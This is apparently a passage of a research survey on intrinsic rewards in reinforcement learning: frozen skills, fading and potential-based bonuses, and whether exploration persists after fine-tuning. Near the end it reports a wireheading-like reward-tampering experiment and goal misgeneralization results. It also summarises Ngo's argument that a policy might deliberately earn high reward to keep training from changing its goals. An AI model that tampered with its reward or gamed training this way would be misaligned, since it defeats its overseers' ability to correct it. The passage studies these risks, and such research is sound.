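Groth and colleagues also remark in their introduction that a policy trained for a later task "might also be biased towards exploration as a side-effect". Their experiments don't test whether exploration persists in this way, because the lifting policy starts from random weights and the results measure only how well it lifts. A test would require fine-tuning a curious snapshot on lifting and checking whether the arm still went after the blue cube while securely holding the red one.

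### Frozen skills under a new controller

A system with many frozen behaviours needs a way to choose among them. Training a controller to do this worked poorly on URLB. Two methods from 2026 instead let a language model or a person choose.

In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a large language model reads a game's source code and writes small programs that each define a skill. For instance, the program for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If stone is missing, it switches to the skill for mining stone, which may require a wooden pickaxe. A single policy receives the name of the skill currently needed and earns a reward for completing it. These rewards aren't intrinsic in the same sense as novelty or empowerment, because they depend on the language model's knowledge of games. However, they come before the test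 tasks and don't use the game's own rewards.

In a large dungeon game, the system produced about 90 skills per run. A language model then wrote programs that called these skills to complete four tasks of up to 11 stages, with no further training of the policy. The average score was 50.5. An agent pretrained on the game's own rewards and fine-tuned separately for each task scored 47.9, and agents trained only on the tasks scored 12.2. The fine-tuned agent still scored higher on the two tasks that required going deeper into the dungeon. All the trained agents played with a rule that kept their health from falling too low, so the scores don't apply to the normal game.

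One of the discovered skills is a form of exploration. In a dark mine, the agent repeatedly walks to the edge of the lit area and places a torch there, moving steadily into unknown territory as the lit area grows. The frozen policy retains this skill, but the planning program decides when to use it. If the program never calls the skill, nothing prompts the agent to advance into the dark, so an exploratory skill can persist without any tendency to explore.

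In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this division to let a human control an agent by choosing its skills. Simulated robots first learn sumo, air hockey or boxing by playing against earlier versions of themselves. A high-level policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy turns the skill into movements. The low-level policy is trained on the game's reward plus a DIAYN-like reward for making the skills distinguishable, so this pretraining isn't reward-free. After training, they discard the high-level policy and assign each skill to a key.

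Five people, including two of the study's authors, used the frozen skills to steer the robots through mazes and push a cube. After no more than five minutes of practice, they succeeded in at least 84 percent of attempts on each task. The training games had included no cubes and no walls that the robots could bump into. The low-level policy senses only the robot's own body, so the person at the keyboard did any searching in the maze.

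The effect of a skill also depends on what the robot was doing before. The air-hockey arm moves to a region of the table and stays there when it is held to one skill, but it makes fast strikes at the puck when it switches between skills. The boxing robot punches hardest when it switches from a skill that leans it backwards. Testing frozen skills one at a time, whether for safety or for playing ability, would miss these combinations.

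### Unwanted skills

Freezing a policy preserves its harmful behaviours as well as its useful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning would eventually weaken a behaviour that reduces reward, and a learner that can call the frozen policy as an extra action can learn not to call it. Behavior Transfer's flights offer no such protection during training, because they hand control to the frozen policy without regard to value. If that policy tends to drive the office robot down the stairs, a long flight near the stairwell may do so too, even if the new network has learned to avoid them.

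Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, try to keep such skills from forming. During pretraining, a person watches short clips of the agent and labels each one with a category, such as "running" or "jumping", or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The method assigns every skill to one of the wanted categories. In addition to the rewards for exploration and for distinguishable skills, it adds a third, equal to the log of the predicted probability that the behaviour belongs to the skill's assigned category. A skill assigned to running loses about 0.1 per step if the predicted probability of running is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

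Labels are more informative here than the more common form of feedback, in which a person says which of two clips they prefer. With many categories, a comparison seldom involves the category that needs improvement, and Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance of a comparison being informative shrinks in proportion to the number of categories. In a flat 2D world, skills trained on preferences began to miss whole regions once there were four target regions, while skills trained on labels covered up to 16 fairly evenly.

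The labels also indicate how much unguided behaviour is unwanted. Only 15 percent of randomly chosen clips from a simulated quadruped, and 2 percent from a one-legged hopper, fell into a wanted category. Using the label predictor to help choose clips raised the share above half for each body.

After fine-tuning on the walker, quadruped, half cheetah and hopper, the method was more likely than not to beat each of its competitors on a randomly chosen task. Before fine-tuning, its advantage over the preference-based method was too small to be certain. These results used up to 1,400 simulated labels computed from the rewards of the test tasks, so the pretraining had indirect access to those tasks, which the unguided methods in the comparison lacked. In the only trial with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, in the 2D world with four categories. The resulting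 skills resembled those from simulated labels.

The study presents unsafe behaviour as a reason for human guidance but measures whether skills suit tasks such as running. Its method also works during pretraining, so it can't remove a skill from a policy that is already frozen. A labeller can judge only the behaviour in the clips, and a skill that looks harmless on an open floor may still be harmful near a staircase or right after another skill has left the robot off balance.

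## Intrinsic rewards that fade or stay on during the task

Instead of preserving the old policy, a designer can keep the intrinsic reward and add it to the task reward. The agent then trains on a mixture,

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{int}}$$

where β sets the weight of the bonus. While β is positive, continued exploration has a simple explanation, because it still earns reward. A leftover tendency or a lasting drive can only show up after the bonus has gone.

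### How a bonus changes the best route

Suppose the office robot can reach the mailroom by a direct route of 10 steps or by a route of 20 steps that enters the archive at step 5. With a delivery worth 1 and γ at 0.99, the returns are 0.904 and 0.818, as before. Now add a bonus of 1/√N for entering the archive, where N counts the robot's visits, including the current one. The direct route is familiar and earns no bonus. Discounted over five steps, the bonus adds 0.951β/√N to the longer route, and the two routes are equally good when

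$$0.818+\frac{0.951\,\beta}{\sqrt N}=0.904,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\approx0.091\sqrt N$$

On the first visit, any β above 0.091 makes the longer route optimal. The table uses a β of 0.5 and treats each trip separately.

| Visit to the archive | Return through the archive | Return by the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.293 | 0.904 |
| 4th | 1.056 | 0.904 |
| 30th | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| 31st | 0.903 | 0.904 |
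| 100th | 0.865 | 0.904 |

If the archive bonus stayed at 1 instead of fading, the flip point would stay at 0.091. With β at 0.5, the robot would go through the archive on every delivery, which would be the correct policy for the reward it receives.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map with this problem. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at one spot near the top. Red dots along a corridor at the bottom change position every episode, so they keep producing RND reward. Agents trained on a mixture of the two rewards were drawn to the dots and earned less task reward than agents trained without a bonus.

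### Fading novelty and fixed schedules

The bonus can shrink because novelty runs out, as it does here by the 31st visit. The timing then depends on β and how quickly the intrinsic reward fades, and both are easy to set badly. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, varied β from 0.01 to 100 and changed the rate of fading over a similarly wide range. Slow-fading rewards disrupted training, while fast-fading ones had too little effect on exploration. In a task where the agent must stop at a goal and stay there, it learned almost nothing when β was very large or very small.

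Alternatively, a schedule can lower β during training, which is known as annealing. Suppose the archive bonus is always 1 and β falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over 1,000 deliveries. The detour remains optimal for about 818 deliveries, whether or not the robot still has anything to find. Once β reaches 0, the optimal policy is again the one for the task alone. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out that with such schedules, the bonus gives no help during the part of training that runs without it.

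The robot's behaviour may not follow the schedule. Training strengthens its preference for the detour for the first 818 deliveries, then weakens it only slowly because the detour loses so little reward. At delivery 900, β is 0.05 and the direct route is better by just 0.039. The difference reaches its full 0.086 only when β reaches 0 at the end of the schedule. The robot is therefore likely to take some detours after that, even with a smooth schedule, because the preference hasn't fully faded.

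### Lowering the bonus when it costs task reward

Chen and colleagues let the task results set the weight. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward alone and another on the mixture. It requires the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without a bonus. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so the current task policy stands in for it. The mixed policy maximises

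$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left((1+\mu)\,r_t^{\text{task}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{int}}\right)\right]$$

where μ is a multiplier that the software adjusts. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, μ rises, and when it earns more, μ falls. Only the ratio between the two rewards affects which policy is best, so the effective weight of the bonus is β/(1 + μ). In the office, with β at 0.5 and an archive bonus that doesn't fade, the detour stops being optimal once μ exceeds 4.5.

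In the map with the red dots, μ fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, before the agent had found the task reward, and rose after about 1 million. Agents trained with EIPO earned more reward than agents trained on a mixture of task and intrinsic rewards, and slightly more than those trained on task reward alone.

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with RND as the intrinsic reward. Chen and colleagues estimated how likely a run of one method was to outscore a run of another. An ordinary RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating task reward alone, so on average it made no difference. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating task reward alone, and a 0.59 probability of beating a version whose bonus decayed linearly. In a smaller set of games, no fixed weight consistently improved RND.

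In most games μ rose over time, as expected if exploration becomes less useful. In Carnival it fell near the end of training, just as the score jumped, so a schedule that steadily reduced exploration would have cut it when it may have been helping. EIPO's advantage is less certain where exploration matters most. In games where RND outperforms task reward alone, EIPO's average normalised score was 436, compared with 427 for the best RND variant, but both confidence intervals run from about 100 to more than 850. The gains were also less consistent when ICM supplied the intrinsic reward.

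EIPO suppresses only exploration that reduces task reward. If two routes to the mailroom both take 10 steps, the robot gets more reward by choosing the more novel one. The effective weight also never reaches 0, because that would require an infinite μ. Chen and colleagues compare game scores, which show when exploration helped overall, but not whether the agent would keep exploring without the bonus. The task policy would be a good one to test for this, because it receives no intrinsic reward but shares its image-processing layers with the policy that does.

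### Policies with different weights in one network

*Never Give Up* uses a bonus that does not fade, but keeps it out of the final policy by training 32 policies in one network, each with its own bonus weight β between 0 and 0.3. The network takes β as an input and estimates the action values for that weight. Setting β to 0 selects the policy trained on task reward alone, so behaviour changes immediately, as it does when someone changes a skill variable.

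The policies also use different discount factors, with γ at 0.997 for the task policy and 0.99 for the most exploratory one. The exploratory policy's γ is lower because intrinsic reward arrives at almost every step, so maximizing it requires less foresight.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested what happens at β = 0 by comparing it with β = 0.3 in the same trained network. In Q*bert the two policies scored almost the same, and the researchers suspect that both had converged on the task policy. In Pitfall! and Beam Rider the policies behaved very differently. In Montezuma's Revenge the exploratory policy (β = 0.3) scored higher. Scoring above 16,000 in that game requires reaching the second level, which takes many actions that bring no immediate gain and sometimes can't be undone.

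These comparisons use game scores, which don't measure exploration. For Pitfall!, the researchers also counted rooms, and the agent visited 46 per episode on average and crossed 14 before its first task reward. They state that all their reported numbers come from the β = 0 policy. If that includes the room count, a policy with no bonus of its own explored widely. However, an agent has to cross many rooms to score in this game, so the usefulness of exploration for scoring explains the result.

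The shared weights had mixed effects. In Pong, an agent with a single policy at β = 0.3 scored −9.4, while the β = 0 policy from the family of 32 scored 19.6. In Breakout, the β = 0 policy scored 533, compared with 838 for the same base agent without any bonus. In Beam Rider, the scores were about 69,000 and 111,000 respectively. The researchers suspect that features learned for the intrinsic reward interfere with learning the task, which would be a lasting effect of that reward but would not make the agent explore.

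### Separate networks for exploring and for the task

Schäfer and colleagues separate the two policies completely. An exploration policy trains on the mixture and acts in the environment. A task policy with its own parameters learns from the recorded data, which contain only task rewards. Because the data come from a different policy, two of their three versions weight each recorded action by how many times as often the task policy would choose it. If the exploration policy turns towards the mailroom 10 percent of the time and the task policy would do so 50 percent of the time, the recorded turn counts five times.

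This made learning less sensitive to β, and on some tasks the agents needed up to 40 percent fewer interactions. But on a 14 by 14 grid with a goal in the far corner, an ordinary actor-critic agent with a count bonus had an average return of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for the decoupled version. In a hallway with 20 empty cells on either side of the goal, the decoupled agent did better, with 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the ordinary one.

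In the hallway, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 each time it has stayed there for 10 steps. Moving right or staying put gives a reward of −0.01, and moving left gives 0. Most of the ordinary agents and some of the decoupled agents learned to reach the goal and then moved back and forth between it and the cell on its left.

Moving back and forth for 10 steps incurs a penalty of 0.05, while staying for 10 steps incurs 0.10 before the reward of 1 arrives. An agent that has never stayed long enough to earn that reward therefore loses less by moving, and Schäfer and colleagues give much the same explanation. Task policies that had never received intrinsic reward also moved back and forth, so the behaviour need not be left over from exploring.

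In a further test, the exploration policy trained on intrinsic reward alone. On a 10 by 10 grid, the task policy still learned the task, although the explorer never earned high task returns. A task policy can therefore benefit from exploration without adopting the explorer's behaviour. In the longer hallway, the task policy did worse, apparently because the two policies had become too different. Penalising the KL divergence between them kept them more similar and made the results steadier. If the penalty kept some of the explorer's behaviour in the task policy, that behaviour would come from the training objective, as with the diffusion policy described earlier.

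### Bonuses that cancel out

A bonus can stay on permanently without changing the optimal policy if it has the right form. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for what is now called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus is the discounted change in potential,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let the archive have a potential of 1 and every other place a potential of 0, with γ at 0.99. Entering the archive earns 0.99. Leaving it on the next step costs 1, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.99, so the visit earns nothing overall. Over an episode of N steps, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way:

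$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end of the episode is 0, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) for every route from the same starting point, so the bonus doesn't change which route has the highest return.

An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't meet this condition. The robot receives 1/√N for entering the archive and loses none of it when it leaves. The bonus also depends on the robot's earlier visits, so no fixed Φ(s) can reproduce it. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that intrinsic rewards may change the optimal policy but have often led to better policies in practice.

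Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. The optimal policy stays the same if the agent's current action does not affect the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t, where Φ_t is the potential at step t. They converted an ordinary bonus to this form by leaving it unchanged until the last step, then subtracting the accumulated total. On the archive route with β at 1, the robot receives 1 at step 5 and loses 1.16 at step 20. Discounted to the start of the trip, both are worth 0.951.

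The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions, so Forbes and colleagues exclude empowerment. This seems right for estimates based on the agent's own later behaviour, but the exact empowerment of a state is a maximum over all ways of acting, so it doesn't depend on what the agent does later. A designer could use it as the potential Φ. The robot would then gain a bonus for moving into open space and lose it on leaving, so it would have no long-term reason to prefer open space.

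Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in DoorKey, a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state within the current episode, so it never faded over training. The table gives the results for the largest bonus they tried.

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length afterwards |
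|---|---|---|
| None | did not succeed | – |
| Ordinary | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted | did not succeed | – |
| Converted, with the average bonus subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The ordinary bonus made episodes about 11 steps longer than the successful converted version, so the agent was still wandering to collect the bonus after it had learned the task. The plain conversion failed even though the theorem applies to it. Its bonus is positive until a large penalty at the end, and Forbes and colleagues suggest that this teaches the agent to assign low value to places it reaches late in an episode, which are often the places it needs to explore. Subtracting the average removes most of that effect.

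*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a longer treatment of the method, says that an agent cannot exploit such a bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy. The method relies on the agent being able to exploit the bonus before then. The subtraction comes so late that the agent doesn't immediately learn that exploring gains it nothing. If a robot trained this way still makes detours late in training, it is probably because it hasn't yet learned how much they reduce its total reward.

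All the episode lengths in the table come from agents whose bonus was still on. One way to measure how long the wandering lasts once the bonus is off would have been to take the agent trained with the ordinary bonus, train it for longer with the bonus weight set to 0, and record how quickly its episode length fell from 62 steps towards 51.

### A searched reward and a shortcut

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, studied an intrinsic reward that stays on at full weight throughout training. The agent has four "needs", each a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something each reduce one of them. The intrinsic reward is the fall in a weighted sum of squares,

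$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\sum_k w_k\left(h_{k,t}^2-h_{k,t+1}^2\right)$$

where w_k is the weight of need k and h_{k,t} is its size at step t. In the reward that the study selected, opening a door for the first time in an episode takes that need from 0.5 to 0. With a weight of 0.406, this earns 0.406 × 0.25, or about 0.10. The need doesn't refill, so later doors earn nothing. Only the need for new views grows back, over about 258 steps.

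Apart from the discount factor, this is a potential-based reward whose potential is the negative of the weighted sum. But the potential isn't fixed at 0 at the end of an episode, so the total of this reward over the episode depends on which needs the agent has reduced by then, and the reward can still change the optimal policy. That total can't exceed 0.64, the weighted sum at the start of an episode.

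Metoyer searched for good weights, reductions and refill rates with CMA-ES, which samples mostly near candidates that have done well, and separately with random search. Each method tried 120 candidates on two tasks, DoorKey and one in which the agent unlocks a door to pick up a box. Metoyer then used the best reward from each search on KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key in a side room and open a locked door elsewhere. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, with 20 seeds per row.

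| Reward added to the task reward | Average success rate | Seeds that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.064 | 0 |
| Best reward from random search | 0.298 | 0 |
| Best reward from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 |

The hand-designed reward had an advantage, since on this task it counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door. The study transferred the reward function. Every agent started from random weights and kept receiving the intrinsic reward, so the results don't show whether exploratory behaviour persists in a trained policy.

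Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and an extra action that set all four needs to 0. Taking this action at the start of an episode earned the full 0.64 at once. After that, picking up the key or opening the door earned no intrinsic reward, so the agent lost most of its guidance towards the goal. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on task reward alone. The number of seeds that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4.

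In the last tenth of training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, whereas an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14.3 percent. The data therefore don't suggest compulsive pressing, and the agents' policies were still not far from random. Metoyer had decided in advance to label the behaviour "wireheading-like" if the median was more than one press per episode and learning fell well below the task-only level. The term means that the agent tampers with its reward signal instead of earning the reward as intended. The poor learning is better evidence for the label than the number of presses, because long failed episodes contain many presses by chance, and Metoyer concedes that this made the first criterion too weak.

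These agents had the reset action from the first training step, so most of them never learned the exploratory behaviour that might have persisted. Introducing the action after an agent had learned to explore would be more informative. Once the agent had taken it, further exploration would earn almost no intrinsic reward in that episode, so any exploration that continued would need an explanation other than that reward.

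### Language models

Reinforcement learning on correct answers can make a language model's repeated attempts at a problem more alike. This matters when one correct attempt is enough, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, counter it with a skill-discovery reward. The prompt begins with a strategy number z between 1 and N, and the model earns a bonus for text that is more likely under that number than under the average of all N:

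$$r^{\text{MI}}=\sum_t\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

x is the problem, y_t is the next token (a word or part of a word), and y_{<t} is the text so far. If there are four strategies, and a token has a probability of 0.8 under strategy 2 and 0.1 under each of the others, its average probability is 0.275. Writing that token under strategy 2 then earns a bonus of log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. The full reward adds this bonus to the reward for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model.

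Distinct strategies help even when they are no better on average. If two independent attempts each have a 50 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. If one strategy succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and each is tried once, at least one succeeds 91 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the gain over the original model, both of which are functions of the mutual information. The proof assumes that the strategies together reproduce the original model's distribution of answers, and that strategies which differ more from the original also differ more in how often they succeed.

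On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen 2.5-7B's chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by 3.4 percent, without lowering its success rate on single attempts. It also helped a Llama model, but a smaller model already trained in mathematical reasoning got worse.

UpSkill applies its mutual-information reward at every update, so the model was still being rewarded for variety when training ended. As with other skill methods, much of that variety also comes from the software, which gives the model a different strategy number for each attempt.

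Shah and colleagues also report gains when they trained without correct answers, which is close to reward-free pretraining. Training such a model further on correctness alone, with the strategy numbers still in the prompts, would test whether the strategies stay distinct. They would probably merge on problems where one strategy is clearly better. Where several strategies lead to the right answer, rewarding correctness would do little to change them, so the differences could remain.

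## Telling a lasting drive from a leftover tendency

A language model that kept its distinct strategies only because training on correctness didn't discourage them would be showing a leftover tendency. To detect a lasting drive, an experimenter has to test an agent where exploring lowers task reward and where the movements it learned in pretraining no longer lead to new states. Researchers disagree about whether to expect a lasting drive under those conditions.

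### Why a drive might outlast its reward

The first version of Richard Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, posted in August 2022, distinguishes two ways a policy can choose actions. A policy follows heuristics if it goes straight from a representation of the situation to an action. It pursues goals if it represents possible outcomes and picks the action that leads to those it values most. For example, an office robot following a heuristic turns left at the fire extinguisher, while one pursuing a goal turns whichever way leads to a room it hasn't seen.

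Ngo expects goals to carry over best to new tasks when training has reinforced them in many different environments. His examples include curiosity and empowerment, because they are useful almost everywhere. Suppose the robot trains in 50 buildings, and in 40 of them looking around helps it find the parcel sooner. Unlike a separate rule for each building, a general preference for unseen rooms would still apply in a 51st building, even with the parcel in plain sight.

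In the later version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann apply this reasoning to curiosity rewards, as an example of a reward that is wrong in the same way across many tasks. They write that policies trained on a curiosity reward might learn to pursue novel states consistently, "even when that conflicts with aligned goals" (goals that match what people want). The example is hypothetical and not based on an experiment. After reward-free pretraining, the goal of pursuing novel states would also have to survive fine-tuning.

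A goal might survive training if the policy understood that it was being trained and deliberately earned high reward to keep further updates from changing its goals. A simulated quadruped does not understand its training, and Ngo thought in 2022 that most existing policies chose their actions mainly by heuristics.

### Why task training might remove it

The opposing argument is that training on a task eventually removes any behaviour that lowers task reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann accept this in theory, but add that random exploration is often too slow in practice to find the highest-reward strategies. Campos and colleagues' agents relied less on the frozen exploration policy as they got better at each game, which is consistent with the opposing argument.

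The theory rests on convergence theorems, which state the conditions under which an algorithm is certain to reach an optimal policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner illustrates how strong that guarantee would be. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, the algorithm would keep passing that value back from state to state until the best policy was to travel there and take it. A robot trained under the same conditions would eventually stop taking any detour that lowered its return.

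Turner replies that the conditions don't hold for real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The office robot doesn't meet them either if its deliveries never take it to the west wing.

The theorems also don't rule out a detour that doesn't lower the agent's return. The argument therefore applies only to behaviour that the task penalises, and only in situations where the agent trains.

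Turner thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a robot rewarded for binning rubbish gets better at noticing rubbish and carrying it to the bin, but doesn't necessarily come to want the reward itself. He limits this claim to algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and use no model of the environment. If he is right, the computations that an intrinsic reward has strengthened remain after that reward is switched off.

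He also expects agents to end up pursuing something that accompanied reward during training. If the robot was rewarded for curiosity and usually found new rooms behind closed doors, it may have learned to seek closed doors rather than novelty. A test that offers novelty only behind closed doors could not show which it had learned to seek.

### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Experimental evidence suggests that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the only reward was a coin worth 10 points, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally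 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that agents could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. However, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect its estimates. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the real goal, so value estimates alone are a poor guide to what an agent will do.

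This experiment doesn't settle whether a drive can outlast its reward, because running to the right led to the coin in every training level and the agents weren't trained further after the coin moved. Curiosity from reward-free pretraining is harder to retain, because fine-tuning keeps updating the policy while detours lower its return.

One result suggests that such updates would work. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often. But those agents had seen randomly placed coins from the start of training, so the result doesn't show how easily an established preference can be removed. In a maze with cheese as the reward, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area.

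Fine-tuning also weakens a preference more slowly when the preference rarely lowers the return. Suppose a detour loses 0.086 in 1 percent of buildings and nothing in the others. The average loss is then 0.00086, and by the earlier junction calculation the preference would take about 660,000 steps to fall from 98 to 50 percent, compared with 6,600 if the detour lost 0.086 in every building.

Training can instead minimise regret, the gap between the best possible return and the one the agent gets. In the costly buildings this gap is 0.086, however rare they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when trained to approximately maximise average return, but not when trained to minimise its worst expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't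 always find the ideal policy.

### Keys that open nothing

Another of Langosco and colleagues' tests comes closer to option-seeking. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered their discounted return.

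The agents that collected spare keys were more likely to have learned to approach anything that looked like a key than to keep their options open. A spare key would be useful if more chests turned up, but the agents sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what they were already carrying.

Valuing a means for its own sake can do more harm than this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent that treats instrumental goals as final ones produces highly undesirable outcomes. The paper is about reward functions learned from people's choices, so it shows how harmful this confusion could be but not how likely training is to cause it.

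Language-model agents can be drawn to useless keys too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moves through a grid to a goal. It reliably handles a version where it needs a key to open a door on the way, but the key still systematically influences its behaviour when there is no door. Nobody had rewarded this agent for novelty or options. It may have learned from text that keys usually matter, and the prompt may add to the effect.

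*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, has a two-phase structure more like that of pretraining and fine-tuning. An agent managing a stock portfolio first pursues an instrumental goal, then has to return to its original one. The researchers ensured that it started the second phase with at least 95 percent of its holdings in stocks that suited the instrumental goal. Whatever persists comes from the portfolio and the text in the agent's context, whereas in a pretrained robot it would have to come from the weights.

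### Outcome devaluation

Because animals can't report why they act, psychologists' standard method for telling their habits from goal-directed actions is a test called outcome devaluation, which dates from experiments by Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. As the review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes it, an animal first learns to do something for food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, most often by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The behaviour counts as a habit if the animal keeps pressing and as goal-directed if it stops.

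*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version. Before the test, each mouse had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavoured drink. On one day this was the flavour it had earned by pressing the lever, and on another a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

Pressing the lever produced no drink during these tests because feedback would let the subject learn while being tested, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The paper also reports five experiments in which repetition failed to make people's behaviour more habitual, so long practice alone doesn't show that a behaviour is a habit.

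Turning off the robot's intrinsic reward is not a form of devaluation. In a devaluation test, the mouse has already experienced the change in the outcome's value before it is tested. The reward isn't an input to the robot's actor, so the actor behaves as before whether its behaviour is habitual or goal-directed.

A closer equivalent to prefeeding would be to freeze the robot's weights, guide it through the archive at the start of an episode, bring it back to the corridor and see where it goes. As a control, the experimenter could guide it round the mailroom instead. If the robot goes to the archive in both cases, it is following a habit. If it skips the archive after just seeing it and picks a room it hasn't seen, its choice depends on what is new.

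An agent without a memory will fail this test and look habitual whatever it learned. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of a similar error in research on people, where goal-directed actions look like habits if the devaluation is too weak. The robot's experimenter should therefore also run the test before fine-tuning. If the tour of the archive doesn't change the robot's route in that earlier test, the experimenter can conclude little from the later result.

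Passing a devaluation test would not be enough to establish a drive. A robot looking for a hidden parcel should also skip a room it has just searched. The test shows whether behaviour depends on its outcome, so the experimenter still has to find out whether the task rewards that outcome.

### An experiment on exploration

A more decisive experiment would compare three groups of agents with the same architecture, including a recurrent memory:

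- **Exploration-pretrained agents** first train on the *Never Give Up* reward, which doesn't fade and has taught agents to search mazes they had never seen.
- **Random-reward agents** train for just as long on a meaningless reward. A fixed random network turns each observation into a number, with a different network for each agent, and the software rescales the numbers to match the exploration reward in average and spread.
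- **Task-only agents** start the task with random weights.

The task-only group provides the baseline missing from the Self-Reference measurements. The random-reward group controls for the changes that any long pretraining makes to a network. Such pretraining can teach an agent to open doors or make it slower to learn, and neither effect would be evidence of a drive.

All agents then get the same fine-tuning on task reward, with a new critic, an empty replay buffer, no exploration bonus and no penalty for departing from the old policy. Unlike in the original *Never Give Up* agent, the network shouldn't receive the previous intrinsic reward as an input in either phase.

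On most trips the parcel is visible, and looking into another room lengthens the delivery from 10 steps to 20. On the other trips the parcel is behind a locked door, and the robot has to fetch a key card. All three groups therefore learn to use the card after the exploration reward has ended, because the task rewards it.

Fine-tuning has to be long. By the junction calculation, a preference for a detour that loses this much reward takes about 12,600 steps just to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent. Real agents will take a different number of steps, so the experimenter should continue until the detour rate has been level for a long time. Saving a copy of each agent at regular intervals would show how the rate changed. Repeating the run with a longer detour that loses more reward would also help.

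The main test uses a new building, with the robot's weights frozen and no random noise added to its actions. The parcel is again in plain sight. The turn that used to lead to the archive now leads to a storeroom that the robot has just been shown, and the only unseen rooms are in a locked wing. A robot that repeats its old movements ends up in the storeroom. To reach an unseen room, it has to pick up the card and unlock the wing, which delays the delivery and earns no reward.

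Two further checks are necessary. One version of the building has the parcel inside the wing, which tests whether agents in every group can get in when the task requires it. In another, a closed door leads to a room the robot has just seen and an open passage leads to one it hasn't. The robot's choice helps distinguish a preference for novelty from the possibility Turner raised, that it has learned to seek closed doors.

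The number of agents matters more than the number of trips, because agents trained from different random seeds can differ greatly. Suppose the share of trips on which an agent enters the wing has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across agents. With 20 agents per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 3 points, so a gap of 10 points would be clear. With three agents per group, the standard error would be about 8 points.

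### A goal behind a one-way door

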